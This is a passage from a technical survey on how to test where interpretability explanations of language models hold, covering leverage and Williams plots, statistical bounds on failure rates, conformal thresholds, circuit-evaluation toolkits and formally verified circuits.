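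Uncertainty grows gradually as leverage passes the warning value. The error in predicting a new observation has variance σ²(1 + h), which includes the noise in that observation. Its standard deviation is 1.05σ at two units and 1.10σ at three, an increase of about 4%. If the relationship were known to be linear everywhere, such a small increase would be a poor reason to reject the second prompt. The better reason is that few discovery prompts lie that far out, so there is little evidence that the relationship stays linear there.

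Artificially chosen inputs can have much larger leverages. Ash and colleagues fitted a regression to predict diabetes progression from ten measurements, then searched for the values that would give the highest prediction. The resulting point had a leverage of 8.62, compared with a maximum of 0.18 in the training data. It combined high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is impossible because the total includes LDL. Patching in head outputs from different sentences can also create impossible combinations, which leverage might help detect if the explanation is a regression on those outputs.

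### The Williams plot

A Williams plot shows leverage on the horizontal axis and the standardized residual on the vertical axis. The standardized residual is the observed value minus the prediction, divided by the estimated standard deviation of that difference. A vertical line marks h*, and horizontal lines usually mark standardized residuals of 3 and −3. If the explanation is a regression, such as a linear probe that predicts a number from a model's activations, the four regions have the following meanings.

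| Leverage | Residual | What it suggests about the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Small | It holds on this prompt, and the discovery set contains enough variation to support it here |
| Low | Large | It fails on a prompt that looks ordinary, perhaps because a descriptor is missing or the relationship is curved |
| High | Small | It holds on this prompt, but there is little evidence about others like it |
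| High | Large | It fails where it was extrapolating, so the prompt probably lies beyond its domain |

Failures at low leverage are the most worrying because a domain test based on leverage accepts the inputs that produce them. The IOI prompts on which GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name would probably have low leverage.

At high leverage, a small residual is weaker evidence for the explanation if it comes from a discovery prompt than if it comes from a new one, because a high-leverage discovery prompt pulls the fitted line towards itself. If a discovery prompt has residual e and leverage h, refitting the regression without it would give it a residual of e/(1 − h). With a leverage of 0.6, a residual of 0.4 would become 1.0. On a new prompt, a small residual is evidence that the explanation extends beyond the discovery prompts, although one prompt could fit by luck. *Quantitative Structure-Activity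 Relationship Model for HCVNS5B inhibitors* makes a similar distinction between a high-leverage compound in the training set, which improves the model, and one in the test set, whose prediction is unreliable.

A Williams plot can also make a model look better than it is. Serra, Önlü and colleagues (2019), in *An integrated quantitative structure and mechanism of action-activity relationship model*, predicted how strongly drugs bind to a blood protein. Their final model had six features and a warning value of 0.438, which matches 3 × 7/48. Every test compound was inside the domain, but they had only considered models for which this was true, so it is weak evidence about the final model. They had also selected the six features from 24,934, and the leverage formula, which includes only seven parameters, doesn't account for the uncertainty from that selection.

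A compound that nobody has measured has no residual to plot, so Serra and colleagues also used an Insubria graph, which shows leverage against the predicted value.

### Which explanations come from a regression

A circuit found by pruning doesn't come from a regression, so σ²h doesn't measure its sampling variance. Méloux and colleagues describe circuit discovery as estimating an importance score for each component and then applying a selection rule, and a new batch of prompts can produce a different circuit. Leverage could still be computed from the circuit's activations, but it would measure a distance with no special connection to the circuit's error.

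Chemists sometimes use leverage in this looser way too. In *Construction of Quantitative Structure Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models to Predict Potency*, Simeon and Jongkon (2019) drew a Williams plot for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They found almost all of their 2,229 compounds inside the domain and concluded that the domain was well defined. However, Sahigara and colleagues restrict leverage to regression models, and Ash and colleagues point out that leverage is linked to prediction variance only in linear models.

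In interpretability, leverage applies most clearly to a linear probe fitted by least squares. Probes need a stated domain because they can perform much worse on new data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), probes that detect high-stakes conversations scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on data like their training data, where 1 is perfect. On a different dataset, every probe's score fell by 0.20 to 0.28, and the best reached 0.774. Nobody seems to have tested whether leverage identifies the conversations on which such probes fail. The plain leverage formula also doesn't apply to every probe. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses penalized regression to predict places and times, but uses the difference between two average activation vectors for pain and emotion. Logistic regression, another common choice for probes, requires a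 version of the formula that weights each discovery prompt.

One can also fit a regression that approximates a component of the model. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, used Bayesian linear regressions to predict the change that each layer makes from the output of the layer before. The variance of such a prediction is

xᵀΣx + σ²,

where Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the parameters. The first term is σ² times a penalized form of leverage. They used these regressions to predict whether a language model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. For Qwen3-8B the AUROC was 0.829, compared with 0.650 for the probability that the model gave its answer. But a classifier that used the raw activations also reached 0.829, so the regressions added almost nothing. The experiment also doesn't isolate leverage, because the scores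 combined the variance with the size of the residual, and it didn't test where the linear approximation itself fails.

A learned subspace, such as the one trained to hold a city's language, is harder to treat as a regression. Researchers adjust the subspace until interchange interventions give the desired outputs, and the subspace affects those outputs through the rest of the network. A linear approximation of this effect might work near the trained solution, but researchers would have to show that it is accurate before using leverage computed from it.

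### A proposed regression for a circuit's error

One can fit a regression to a pruned circuit's errors, even though the circuit itself isn't a regression. The procedure below, which uses the IOI circuit, is a proposal and hasn't been tested on circuits.

1. Define the gap g as the circuit's logit difference minus the full model's, under a fixed type of ablation. Choose a tolerance, for example 1.0 in either direction.
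2. Choose a few descriptors before looking at the gaps.
3. Run the model and the circuit on many more than 3p prompts, and keep a separate set for checking the result.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts g, and estimate the standard deviation s of its noise.
5. Reject a new prompt if its leverage is above 3p/n. Otherwise, calculate a 95% prediction interval, ĝ ± t·s·√(1 + h), and accept the prompt only if the whole interval is within the tolerance.

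The multiplier t depends on the number of prompts and parameters, and is about 2.01 for 50 prompts and two parameters. Suppose that the single descriptor from the earlier example is the rescaled distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. With invented results of ĝ = −0.4 + 0.2d and s = 0.2, three prompts would give:

| d | Leverage | Predicted gap | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
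| 2 | 0.10 | 0.0 | −0.42 to 0.42 | Accept |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.2 | −0.24 to 0.64 | Reject, because the leverage is too high |
| −2 | 0.10 | −0.8 | −1.22 to −0.38 | Reject, because the gap may be too large |

The prompts at 2 and −2 have the same leverage, so a test based on leverage alone would accept both. The regression uses the circuit's measured errors to separate them, which a distance from the discovery set can't do.

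In this procedure, a small residual on a Williams plot means the regression predicted the gap well, even if the gap is large. If the predicted and actual gaps are both 3, the residual is zero but the circuit fails. An Insubria graph, which plots leverage against the predicted gap, is therefore more useful for deciding whether to trust the circuit.

The prediction interval assumes roughly normal noise with the same variance everywhere. This is doubtful for circuits, since the gap in the subject–verb agreement experiments tended to grow with the size of the model's effect. A random sample can also miss rare failures. GPT-2 small gets only about 0.9% of IOI prompts wrong, so a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing no such prompts. One could add them deliberately, as Zhang and colleagues did when they searched for a circuit on 500 errors and 500 right answers. But this would shift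 the average gap in the regression, so one would have to reweight the prompts before applying the result to ordinary ones.

### When the warning value is unreliable

The warning value 3p/n is below 1 only if there are more than three prompts per parameter. Otherwise, no discovery prompt can exceed it, because a discovery prompt's leverage is at most 1. The enzyme-inhibitor models in *Explainable Multi-Isoform QSAR, PubChem Concordance, and Applicability-Domain-Guided Prioritization* use 100 descriptors and an intercept, so each needs more than 303 training compounds to bring the warning value below 1. A probe with an intercept on the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream needs more than 2,307 prompts. With 1,000 prompts, its warning value would be 2.31.

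Researchers often fit large probes by ridge regression, which penalizes large parameters by an amount λ. The matching form of leverage, ignoring the intercept, is

h_λ = xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x = Σⱼ zⱼ² / (sⱼ² + λ).

Here zⱼ is the size of x along the j-th principal direction of the discovery data, and sⱼ² is the sum of the squared sizes of the discovery prompts along that direction. As with Mahalanobis distance, a direction absent from the discovery set contributes zⱼ²/λ. For transformer activations, *World Properties without World Models* selects λ automatically between 0.01 and 100,000. If zⱼ is 1, the contribution is 100 when λ is 0.01 and 0.00001 when λ is 100,000. The λ that gives the best predictions may therefore hide the unfamiliar directions that a domain test should detect. The penalty also lowers the average leverage below p/n, which makes a threshold of 3p/n too lenient.

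One could choose a separate λ for the domain test. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula, with XᵀX divided by n, to select varied training texts. It recommends λ = 1/(100d) for texts represented by d numbers. A text that points entirely in a new direction then scores at least 100 times the average of the texts already selected. This choice of λ should make unfamiliar prompts easy to detect, but if it differs from the value used to fit the probe, the score no longer describes the variance of the probe's predictions.

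Leverage also doesn't account for curvature, because the formula doesn't use y. If the circuit's gap is really 0.5d² and the 50 discovery prompts in the example lie symmetrically around zero, the best straight line is flat at 0.5. A prompt at d = 2.2 then has a leverage of 0.117, just below the warning value, but its gap is 2.42. Plotting the residuals on the discovery prompts could reveal the curve. Leverage also has mixed results on ordinary prediction problems. In tests by Khurshid and colleagues, where many of the regression models were nonlinear, it did well on Californian house prices but covered only 26.7% of cases for the energy efficiency of buildings.

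Like Mahalanobis distance, leverage doesn't detect gaps in the data. Schultz and colleagues give the example of 50 discovery prompts spaced evenly around a circle. With two descriptors and an intercept, each prompt has a leverage of 0.06. The empty centre has a leverage of 0.02, the lowest possible value, so a leverage test would rate the explanation most reliable there, even though no point inside the circle is farther from the discovery prompts.

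## Testing a proposed boundary

Leverage, distance and density can each suggest a boundary beyond which an explanation stops holding. Checking that boundary requires testing the explanation on new inputs, in a way that could prove the boundary wrong. The following procedure combines steps from several papers, but nobody seems to have run all of it on one circuit.

1. Write down the claim: the stated domain, the type of ablation, the discrepancy d, the tolerance ε and the highest acceptable failure rate.
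2. Fix the domain test, including its threshold.
3. Collect fresh inputs from well inside the boundary, from near it and from outside it.
4. Run the full model and the explanation on every input and record the discrepancy.
5. Compare the failure rates on the two sides with each other and with the rate in the claim.

A failure rate clearly above the limit inside the boundary refutes the stated domain. A low failure rate outside suggests that the boundary excludes inputs for no good reason, but doesn't refute the stated domain.

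Inputs near a proposed boundary show whether it is in the right place. If a distance measure defines the domain, these are the inputs just above and below the threshold. If the domain is described in words, one can edit an ordinary prompt until it no longer fits the description. For example, inserting "Mary was happy" into an IOI sentence makes both names appear twice and changes little else.

### Fixing the claim before the test

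Researchers should fix every part of the claim before they see any results, because each part can change the outcome. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives the example of interchange interventions that swap each variable with probability p. A typical test changes only a few variables at p = 0.1 and about half of them at p = 0.5, so a high score at 0.1 doesn't imply a high score at 0.5.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares the faithfulness scores of circuits with their performance on held-out prompts. In some pairs of circuits, the one with the higher score performs worse. Among such pairs from one discovery method, scored under zero ablation, it performed worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points. Changing the ablation changed how often the worse circuit scored higher, even for the same circuits. Someone who tries several ablations and reports only the best result could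 therefore make a poor boundary look good.

The list of candidate answers is part of the claim too. Zhang and colleagues count a circuit as agreeing with the model if both score the same candidate highest, and for IOI the only candidates are the two names. This comparison would not detect that the circuit's top prediction was "them", as happened on one IOI prompt.

### Holding out whole families of prompts

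Testing on new sentences from the same 15 IOI templates can't show whether an explanation depends on the templates' wording. Researchers could instead find the circuit on eight templates, set the threshold on three others and test on the remaining four. They could also test on sentence forms that no template contains, such as passives, if the stated domain includes them.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares families of prompts that differ in only one respect, which makes a failure easier to explain. A drop in faithfulness counts as a failure only if it exceeds the noise floor. To estimate this floor, the researchers twice resampled a family's 200 test prompts with replacement and recorded the difference between the two faithfulness scores. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences.

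The floor ranged from 1.3 percentage points for one addition variant in Llama to 21.9 for one entity-binding variant in Qwen. With a floor of 21.9, a circuit could lose a fifth of its score on a new family without counting as a failure, so the test could refute a proposed boundary only if the loss was larger than that. For another Qwen variant, the floor was about 122 points, because the empty circuit scored almost as well as the full model and the denominator of the faithfulness score was close to zero. The researchers excluded that comparison as untestable.

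### Scoring a domain test

The table gives invented results for a domain test on 1,000 prompts. The explanation "holds" on a prompt if the discrepancy is within the tolerance.

| Prompts | Explanation holds | Explanation fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, well inside the boundary | 297 | 3 | 300 |
| Accepted, near the boundary | 273 | 27 | 300 |
| Rejected | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| All | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

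The test accepts 600 prompts, so its coverage of this sample is 60%. It makes 30 false acceptances, which are 5% of the accepted prompts and 20% of all failures. It also makes 280 false rejections, which are 33% of the prompts on which the explanation holds. Of the 400 prompts it rejects, 120 are failures. Rejecting 400 prompts at random would catch only about 60, so the test is better than chance at identifying failures.

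These percentages don't apply to ordinary prompts, because the experimenter chose how many to take from each group. To correct for this, one needs a separate random sample from the source that the claim is about. Suppose that in such a sample 72% of prompts are well inside the boundary, 8% are inside but near it, and 20% are outside. Coverage is then 80%, and the failure rate among accepted prompts is

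(0.72 × 1% + 0.08 × 9%) / 0.80 = 1.8%.

An observed failure rate of 1.8% neither refutes nor establishes the claim that at most 2% of accepted prompts fail. With so few failures, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 2.9%.

Counts don't distinguish a small miss from a large one, so the results should also include the average and largest discrepancy on each side of the boundary. The difference between the two averages, like the chemists' ΔRMSEP, can mislead if reported without coverage.

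A distance or density also ranks the inputs, and this ranking can be good even if the threshold is badly placed. The AUROC measures how well the ranking separates failing inputs from the rest. Khurshid and colleagues used an area score alongside coverage at a fixed average error. To calculate it, they smoothed the errors in order of distance and added up the absolute gaps between this curve and the average error. A measure that ranked the inputs exactly backwards would get the same total, so the area score is a poor choice for a domain test. Disagreement between copies of a model came first on both scores, but some of the other measures ranked differently. For example, a Bayesian neural network used to assess other models' predictions came fifth of 11 measures by coverage and second by the area score.

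### How many prompts are enough

If an explanation fails on a share q of the inputs, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n samples produce no failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 prompts and 0.3% for 1,000. A single failure raises this bound to about 4.7/n. With three failures in 300 prompts, as in the first row of the invented table, the bound is about 2.6%.

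Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derived a related bound for the size of the discrepancy. Suppose one wants a value that is probably at least as large as the true 99th percentile. One takes n independent samples, sorts their discrepancies from smallest to largest, and picks the value at position k = ⌈(p + γ)n⌉, where p is 0.99 and γ is a safety margin. This value is too low only if at least k samples fall below the true percentile. The number of samples below it follows a binomial distribution, so the probability that the chosen value is high enough is

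P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1).

The table shows sample sizes that they calculated from this formula. The last column follows from n and γ.

| Percentile | Confidence | Margin γ | Samples needed | Value to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 | Largest |
| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 | 52nd largest |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 | 6th largest |
| 99th | 99% | 0.005 | 1,736 | 9th largest |
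| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 | 16th largest |

For example, if the sixth-largest discrepancy among 1,049 sampled prompts is 0.9, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of all prompts have a discrepancy above 0.9, and so that the explanation holds on at least 99% of them if the tolerance is 1.0. The largest discrepancy among 299 sampled prompts would also give a 95% upper bound on the 99th percentile, but it is usually further above the true percentile than the bound from 1,049.

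Both rules need independent samples, which are harder to get than they seem. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso made their million test pairs from only 1,000 task prompts and 1,000 patch prompts. Seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst pairs used the same patch prompt, so the researchers suggest treating the million pairs as only 1,000 independent samples, which they call an underestimate. With a margin of 0.005, this gives 93% confidence for the 99th percentile.

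If 300 prompts come from 15 templates and the template determines whether the explanation holds, the test has only 15 independent samples. If none fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of failing templates is 18%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent samples would give. Even the 18% bound assumes that the 15 templates are a random sample of all possible templates, which they usually aren't. The IOI prompts that Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used mention only eight objects, so testing more of them can't bound the failure rate for sentences about other objects.

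Repeatedly checking the results can also invalidate a bound. If researchers check after every 100 prompts and stop when the result is favourable, the true error probability is higher than the stated 5%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that are valid at every sample size simultaneously. For scores between 0 and 1, its simplest interval after 1,000 tests extends 0.095 on either side of the average, compared with 0.043 for an interval whose sample size was fixed in advance. A more elaborate version, which adapts to the variance of the scores, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the paper's experiments. Researchers can use either version for a domain test by scoring each failure as 1 and each success as 0, so that the average is the failure rate.

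### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a known error rate. It starts from a nonconformity score, which measures how different an input is from earlier ones. In *Concepts and Applications of Conformal Prediction in Computational Drug Discovery*, Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2019) review how chemists use the method and point out that any measure of the applicability domain can serve as this score.

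Suppose we calculate the score for 99 new prompts, the calibration set, and put the threshold at the 90th smallest value. If the next prompt comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. The scores don't have to follow a normal distribution or any other particular distribution.

The meaning of the guarantee depends on the score. If the score is the distance from the discovery set, the test will reject about 10% of ordinary prompts, but the explanation might fail on many of the prompts it accepts. If the score is the discrepancy between the explanation and the model, and the 90th smallest value is 0.8, the discrepancy should be at most 0.8 on at least 90% of new prompts.

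The 90% guarantee is an average over all prompts from the source. If a domain test accepts half of them, that half could contain every failure, and its failure rate could be as high as 20%. Fixing the domain test first and then calibrating the discrepancy only on accepted prompts gives a guarantee for those prompts. Even a valid guarantee can be too loose to be useful. For example, a calibrated discrepancy of 5 would be larger than the average logit difference in the IOI task.

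All of this requires the calibration prompts and the new prompt to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could arrive is equally probable. Random draws from one source are exchangeable, but prompts from a different source generally aren't exchangeable with them, and their scores may be systematically higher. In their work on 25 protein targets, Cortés-Ciriano and Bender trained conformal predictors on inactive molecules and applied them to active ones, and the intervals didn't contain the true values at the specified rate. A threshold calibrated on two-person IOI prompts could fail in the same way on prompts about three people, as could one calibrated only on prompts that the model answers correctly when it is applied to prompts that the model gets wrong.

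Conformal prediction is useful for setting a threshold within a known source of prompts. It can't show that the threshold works for prompts from other sources, so researchers still need to test held-out prompt families.

### Searching for failures inside the boundary

A random sample can easily miss rare failures, so researchers should also search for them, for example by sorting many prompts by discrepancy and writing variations on the worst ones. One confirmed failure refutes a claim that the explanation holds on every input in the domain.

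For a claim about a failure rate, the search results need weighting, because the search deliberately oversamples failures. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* describes a method for choosing interventions in this way. Let Π be the distribution named in the claim and q̃ the distribution that concentrates on suspected failures. The experimenter samples from the mixture

q = (1 − α)Π + αq̃

and multiplies each result by the weight Π/q, which can't exceed 1/(1 − α).

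Suppose suspicious patches make up 1% of Π, α is 0.5, and q̃ contains only suspicious patches. Suspicious patches then account for 50.5% of the tests, each with a weight of about 0.02, while every other test has a weight of 2. If the explanation fails on all the suspicious patches and no others, the raw failure rate is 50.5%, but the weighted rate is the correct 1%. The same calculation works for prompts if one knows how probable each prompt is under both distributions, which is easy to work out for templates but hard for text that people write.

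If researchers then redraw the boundary to exclude the failures they found, the new boundary needs a test on new inputs.

### Separating an edge from noise

A circuit may fail on some prompts only because of which prompts happened to be used to discover it. To check, researchers can resample the discovery prompts many times, find the circuit again from each sample, and run every version on the same test prompts. The boundary probably isn't an accident of sampling if nearly all the versions fail on the same prompts, but it may be mostly noise if each version fails on different ones. This test is a proposal, though Méloux and colleagues have measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat the discovery.

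One experiment resampled each discovery set 100 times and found a circuit from each version. Across three tasks and three models, the average overlap between pairs of these circuits (Jaccard index) was 0.561, and a circuit's answer differed from the model's on 44% of prompts. With new datasets of the same kind, the overlap was 0.790 and the disagreement 30%. With paraphrased prompts, the overlap was 0.799 and the disagreement 15%, but the paraphrase experiment left out subject–verb agreement, so its averages aren't strictly comparable. Resampling with replacement repeats some prompts and omits about a third of the originals, which may explain part of the lower overlap.

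The edges that a discovery method finds can depend on its settings as well as on the data. On the greater-than task in an instruction-tuned Llama model, two configurations of the same method had similar errors, 19% and 20%, but the sets of edges they found had a Jaccard index of only 0.086. Researchers should repeat the discovery with other reasonable settings before they attribute an edge to the model.

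*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead finds circuits that provably stay the same under a limited number of edits to the discovery set. In GPT-2 small, its IOI circuit used 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for a standard method, and both were perfectly accurate. But the proof only covers changes to the discovery set, so a stable circuit can still fail on new inputs. An accurate circuit may also not be faithful to the full model. On ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits were 95% accurate and the full image classifier was 78% accurate, so the circuits must have disagreed with the classifier on at least 17% of the images.

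### What current tools and proposals ask for

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library from July 2026 that runs six checks on a circuit.

| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Performance when everything outside the circuit takes values from an altered prompt |
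| Ablation | Performance when zeros or averages replace everything outside the circuit |
| Stability | Overlap between circuits from resampled data |
| Robustness | Change in the patching score after edits such as a paraphrase or a swapped name |
| Baseline | Performance compared with other subgraphs of the same size |
| Generalization | Performance on a related task without new discovery |

Patching and ablation can give very different results for the same circuit. Seth and colleagues tested six models on IOI and the greater-than task. Patching scores were at least 0.91 in all 12 cases, while ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. For a circuit that makes a Qwen model refuse harmful requests, patching recovered 85% of the model's behaviour. Zero ablation gave a score of −2.61, meaning the isolated circuit favoured complying. The patching result strongly supports the claim that this circuit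 explains refusal on harmful requests, but the ablation result contradicts it.

The robustness and generalization checks come closest to testing a boundary, but both have gaps. For the refusal circuit, the software did not accept edits that changed the length of a prompt, so the good robustness result doesn't cover them. The generalization check for IOI uses DoubleIO prompts, and its default score divides the circuit's performance on the new task by its performance on the old one. For the published IOI circuit, the logit differences that Nainani and colleagues measured would give 2.722 / 3.119 = 0.87. The full model's logit difference fell further, to 61% of its original value, but the default score leaves out the full model, so the result looks like good transfer. A normalized version of the score includes the full model.

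CircuitKIT's stability results come from only three resamples, which Seth and colleagues list as a limitation. None of the library's six checks requires a stated domain or counts false acceptances. Researchers could use the library for many of the runs in a boundary test, but they would have to specify the boundary themselves.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, do ask for one. Their TRUST framework, from November 2026, grades interpretation methods on five tiers:

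1. The method is accurate and relevant to a particular task.
2. Independent experts can check its results at a realistic scale.
3. Its results are stable, and different users understand them in the same way.
4. It works on other datasets and tasks.
5. Its results lead to predictions that new experiments confirm.

The fourth tier includes "Demarcation of Applicability", a clear definition of where the method works, based on tests across at least dozens of varied tasks. Sanchez and Yu also want tests in controlled settings where the right explanation is known. Under the third tier, researchers should document how they sampled their examples and which ones they excluded. The examples should represent the cases in which people will use the explanations, and those cases are often unusual or high-stakes. Researchers record the evaluation on an accompanying form, the TRUST Card.

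Sanchez and Yu rated four methods, including the iterative random forest that Yu helped to develop, and none fully met the fourth tier. But their framework grades general methods, and a method that works on dozens of tasks can still produce a circuit with a narrow domain. The framework also doesn't specify a failure rate or a sample size, so it can't replace a test of the particular circuit.

### The record to publish

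A published record should let other researchers repeat the test and apply a stricter tolerance if they need one. Several of the items below follow existing recommendations to report the overlap between resampled circuits and the variation in their error (Méloux and colleagues), the details of any adaptive sampling (*Certified Interventional Fidelity*), and the sampling method (Sanchez and Yu). The examples are invented.

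| Item | Example for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The 26 heads and their positions, with all MLP blocks of GPT-2 small in place |
| Stated domain | Sentences that name two people, repeat one name and stop where the other is due |
| Comparison | Mean ablation over three-name sentences, with a tolerance of 1.0 on the gap between logit differences |
| Claim | The explanation fails on at most 2% of accepted prompts |
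| Domain test | The descriptors, distance and threshold, with the date on which the researchers fixed them |
| Prompts | The source of each group, any exclusions, and the templates for discovery, calibration and testing |
| Results | Counts for every group and family, coverage on a random sample, and the average and largest gap on each side |
| Uncertainty | A failure rate of 1.8%, with an interval from 0.7% to 2.9%, the number of independent templates and how often the researchers checked the results |
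| Search for failures | The search method, the number of attempts, any weights and every failure inside the boundary |
| Repeated discovery | The overlap and error of 100 resampled circuits, and the share of them that fail on each test prompt |
| Data | Every test prompt with the outputs of the model and the circuit |

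## Circuits with proved input regions

Random sampling can put an upper bound on the share of inputs on which an explanation may fail, but it can't rule out failures on untested inputs. A proof that covers every input in a region can rule out failures there, which would show that the whole region lies inside the explanation's faithful domain.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits with such proofs. They choose a few inputs x₁, …, xₖ and draw a ball of radius ρ around each. The ball around an image contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ρ. A circuit is input-robust if

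|M(z) − C(z)| ≤ δ for every z in any of the balls.

Here M(z) is the model's output, C(z) is the circuit's output when everything outside the circuit is fixed (to zero in the experiments), and δ is the tolerance.

### Checking a circuit with a verifier

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that the condition holds throughout the region or to find an input that violates it. Verifiers normally examine one network, so Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full model, give both the same input and treat the pair as a single network. The condition to prove is that the two outputs differ by at most δ.

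A one-input network shows why the shared input matters. Let M(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.5 × ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and let the circuit keep only the first term. At x = 0.8 the second term is zero, so the circuit matches the model exactly. If ρ is 0.4, x runs from 0.4 to 1.2 and the missing term is at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the circuit is input-robust for δ = 0.1. If ρ is 0.5, the circuit is not input-robust for the same δ, because the gap at x = 1.3 is 0.15.

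Suppose the verifier bounded the two outputs separately for ρ = 0.4. The model's output lies between 0.4 and 1.3 and the circuit's between 0.4 and 1.2, so the verifier could only conclude that the gap is at most 0.9. With a shared input, the verifier can use the fact that both outputs rise together.

In a real network, each ReLU can be on or off, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Exact checking is NP-hard, so Hadad and colleagues give the verifier 45 seconds for most queries and record "unknown" if it doesn't finish. Their search starts with the full network and tries removing each component in turn, leaving it out only if the smaller circuit still has a proof.

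### A region of patched values

Hadad and colleagues also define patching-robust circuits. The circuit's input stays fixed at x, while the components outside the circuit take the values they would have on some other input z. The circuit's output must stay within δ of M(x) for every z in a region. In the stacked network, the full model receives z and supplies the patched values, while the circuit receives x. The guarantee therefore covers many ablations of the same input, whereas an input-robust circuit's guarantee covers many inputs under one ablation.

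In the experiments, z comes from a small ball around x, so the components outside the circuit keep nearly the values they would have without patching. This makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. With a radius of zero, they would keep exactly those values, and even an empty circuit would pass. Resample ablation with a different sentence or image removes much more information. On handwritten digits, the patching-robust circuits averaged 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 and 23.2 at 0.05. One search for circuits with both guarantees returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results.

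A greedy search can stop too early, because two components that cancel each other out may have to be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both guarantees prevents this if the patching region contains the input region and any combination of reachable activations is itself reachable. The second condition is hard to meet, since the activations in one layer largely determine those in the next.

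### Results on image models

For each circuit, Hadad and colleagues took three images that the network handled well, all from one class if the task had classes. They used two methods and found at least 100 circuits per task with each. The ordinary method checked the gap only on the three images, while the other required a proof that covered the balls around them.

| Task | Components | ρ | δ | Ordinary circuit: size | Ordinary circuits that are input-robust | Proved circuit: size | Time per proved circuit |
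|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Runway position (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The ordinary circuits took less than half a second each. The proofs guarantee that all the proved circuits are input-robust, so the more interesting results are that few of the ordinary ones are and that the proved ones need few extra components. But three images are a very weak test. The comparison doesn't include circuits checked on a thousand random points in each ball, or on points chosen to be difficult, which might have done nearly as well as the proved ones in much less time.

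The pass rate also depends on the criterion for comparing outputs. On digits, 19.2% of ordinary circuits passed when the correct digit's logit could change by at most 2, and 73% passed when the circuit had to preserve only half of the correct digit's original lead over the runner-up.

Proofs over larger balls require larger circuits. At a radius of 0.05, none of the ordinary digit circuits passed, and the proved ones contained 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average. For runway position, a radius of 0.01 required 7.9 of the 8 filters. A proof over a large region may therefore be possible only when the circuit includes almost the entire network and explains very little.

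The proved regions would make an easy domain test that accepts an image if every pixel is within ρ of the same pixel in one of the chosen images. This test would have no false acceptances, but its coverage would be close to zero because two photographs of the same object nearly always differ by more than 0.01 in at least one pixel. One cannot combine the regions for all the digits into a larger domain, since each set of three images has its own circuit. The guarantee is most useful against small deliberate changes to known images.

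Hadad and colleagues respond to the objection about running time by noting that every method with guarantees over continuous regions depends on verifiers. They say verifiers are still too limited for the most advanced models but are improving quickly, and that the method will extend to larger networks as verifiers improve. This is a fair answer about running time, but it doesn't address the small number of natural images in each ball, because a faster verifier can't make a small circuit match the model on inputs where the two differ.

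### Regions for text

One can't change a word slightly, as one can a pixel, but one can slightly change its embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the model. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove which token an attention head attends to most within balls around the embeddings.

One test covered two of the IOI circuit's duplicate token heads on 60 IOI sentences. At a radius of 0.0005, the main target was proved to stay the same on all 60 sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other. This difference adds to the published account, which puts both heads in the same class. A missing proof doesn't show that the target changes, though, because the bounds may be too loose.

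The original sentence is the only actual text inside each ball, because even radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest token swap. The same researchers also tried a region that spans five paraphrases, using a small BERT model. Its corners are real sentences, but one could run the model on all five directly, and most points between them are blends that no text produces.

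Computation time is a problem here too. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method took about 2,700 seconds per sample. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, but the method proved the property in only 41.1%, so about half of the cases are undecided. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the computation the larger model requires, not to a failure of the method. Beyond the first layer, their main results are not strictly proofs, because they rely on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, multiplied by a safety factor. They also have a looser bound that needs no sampling.

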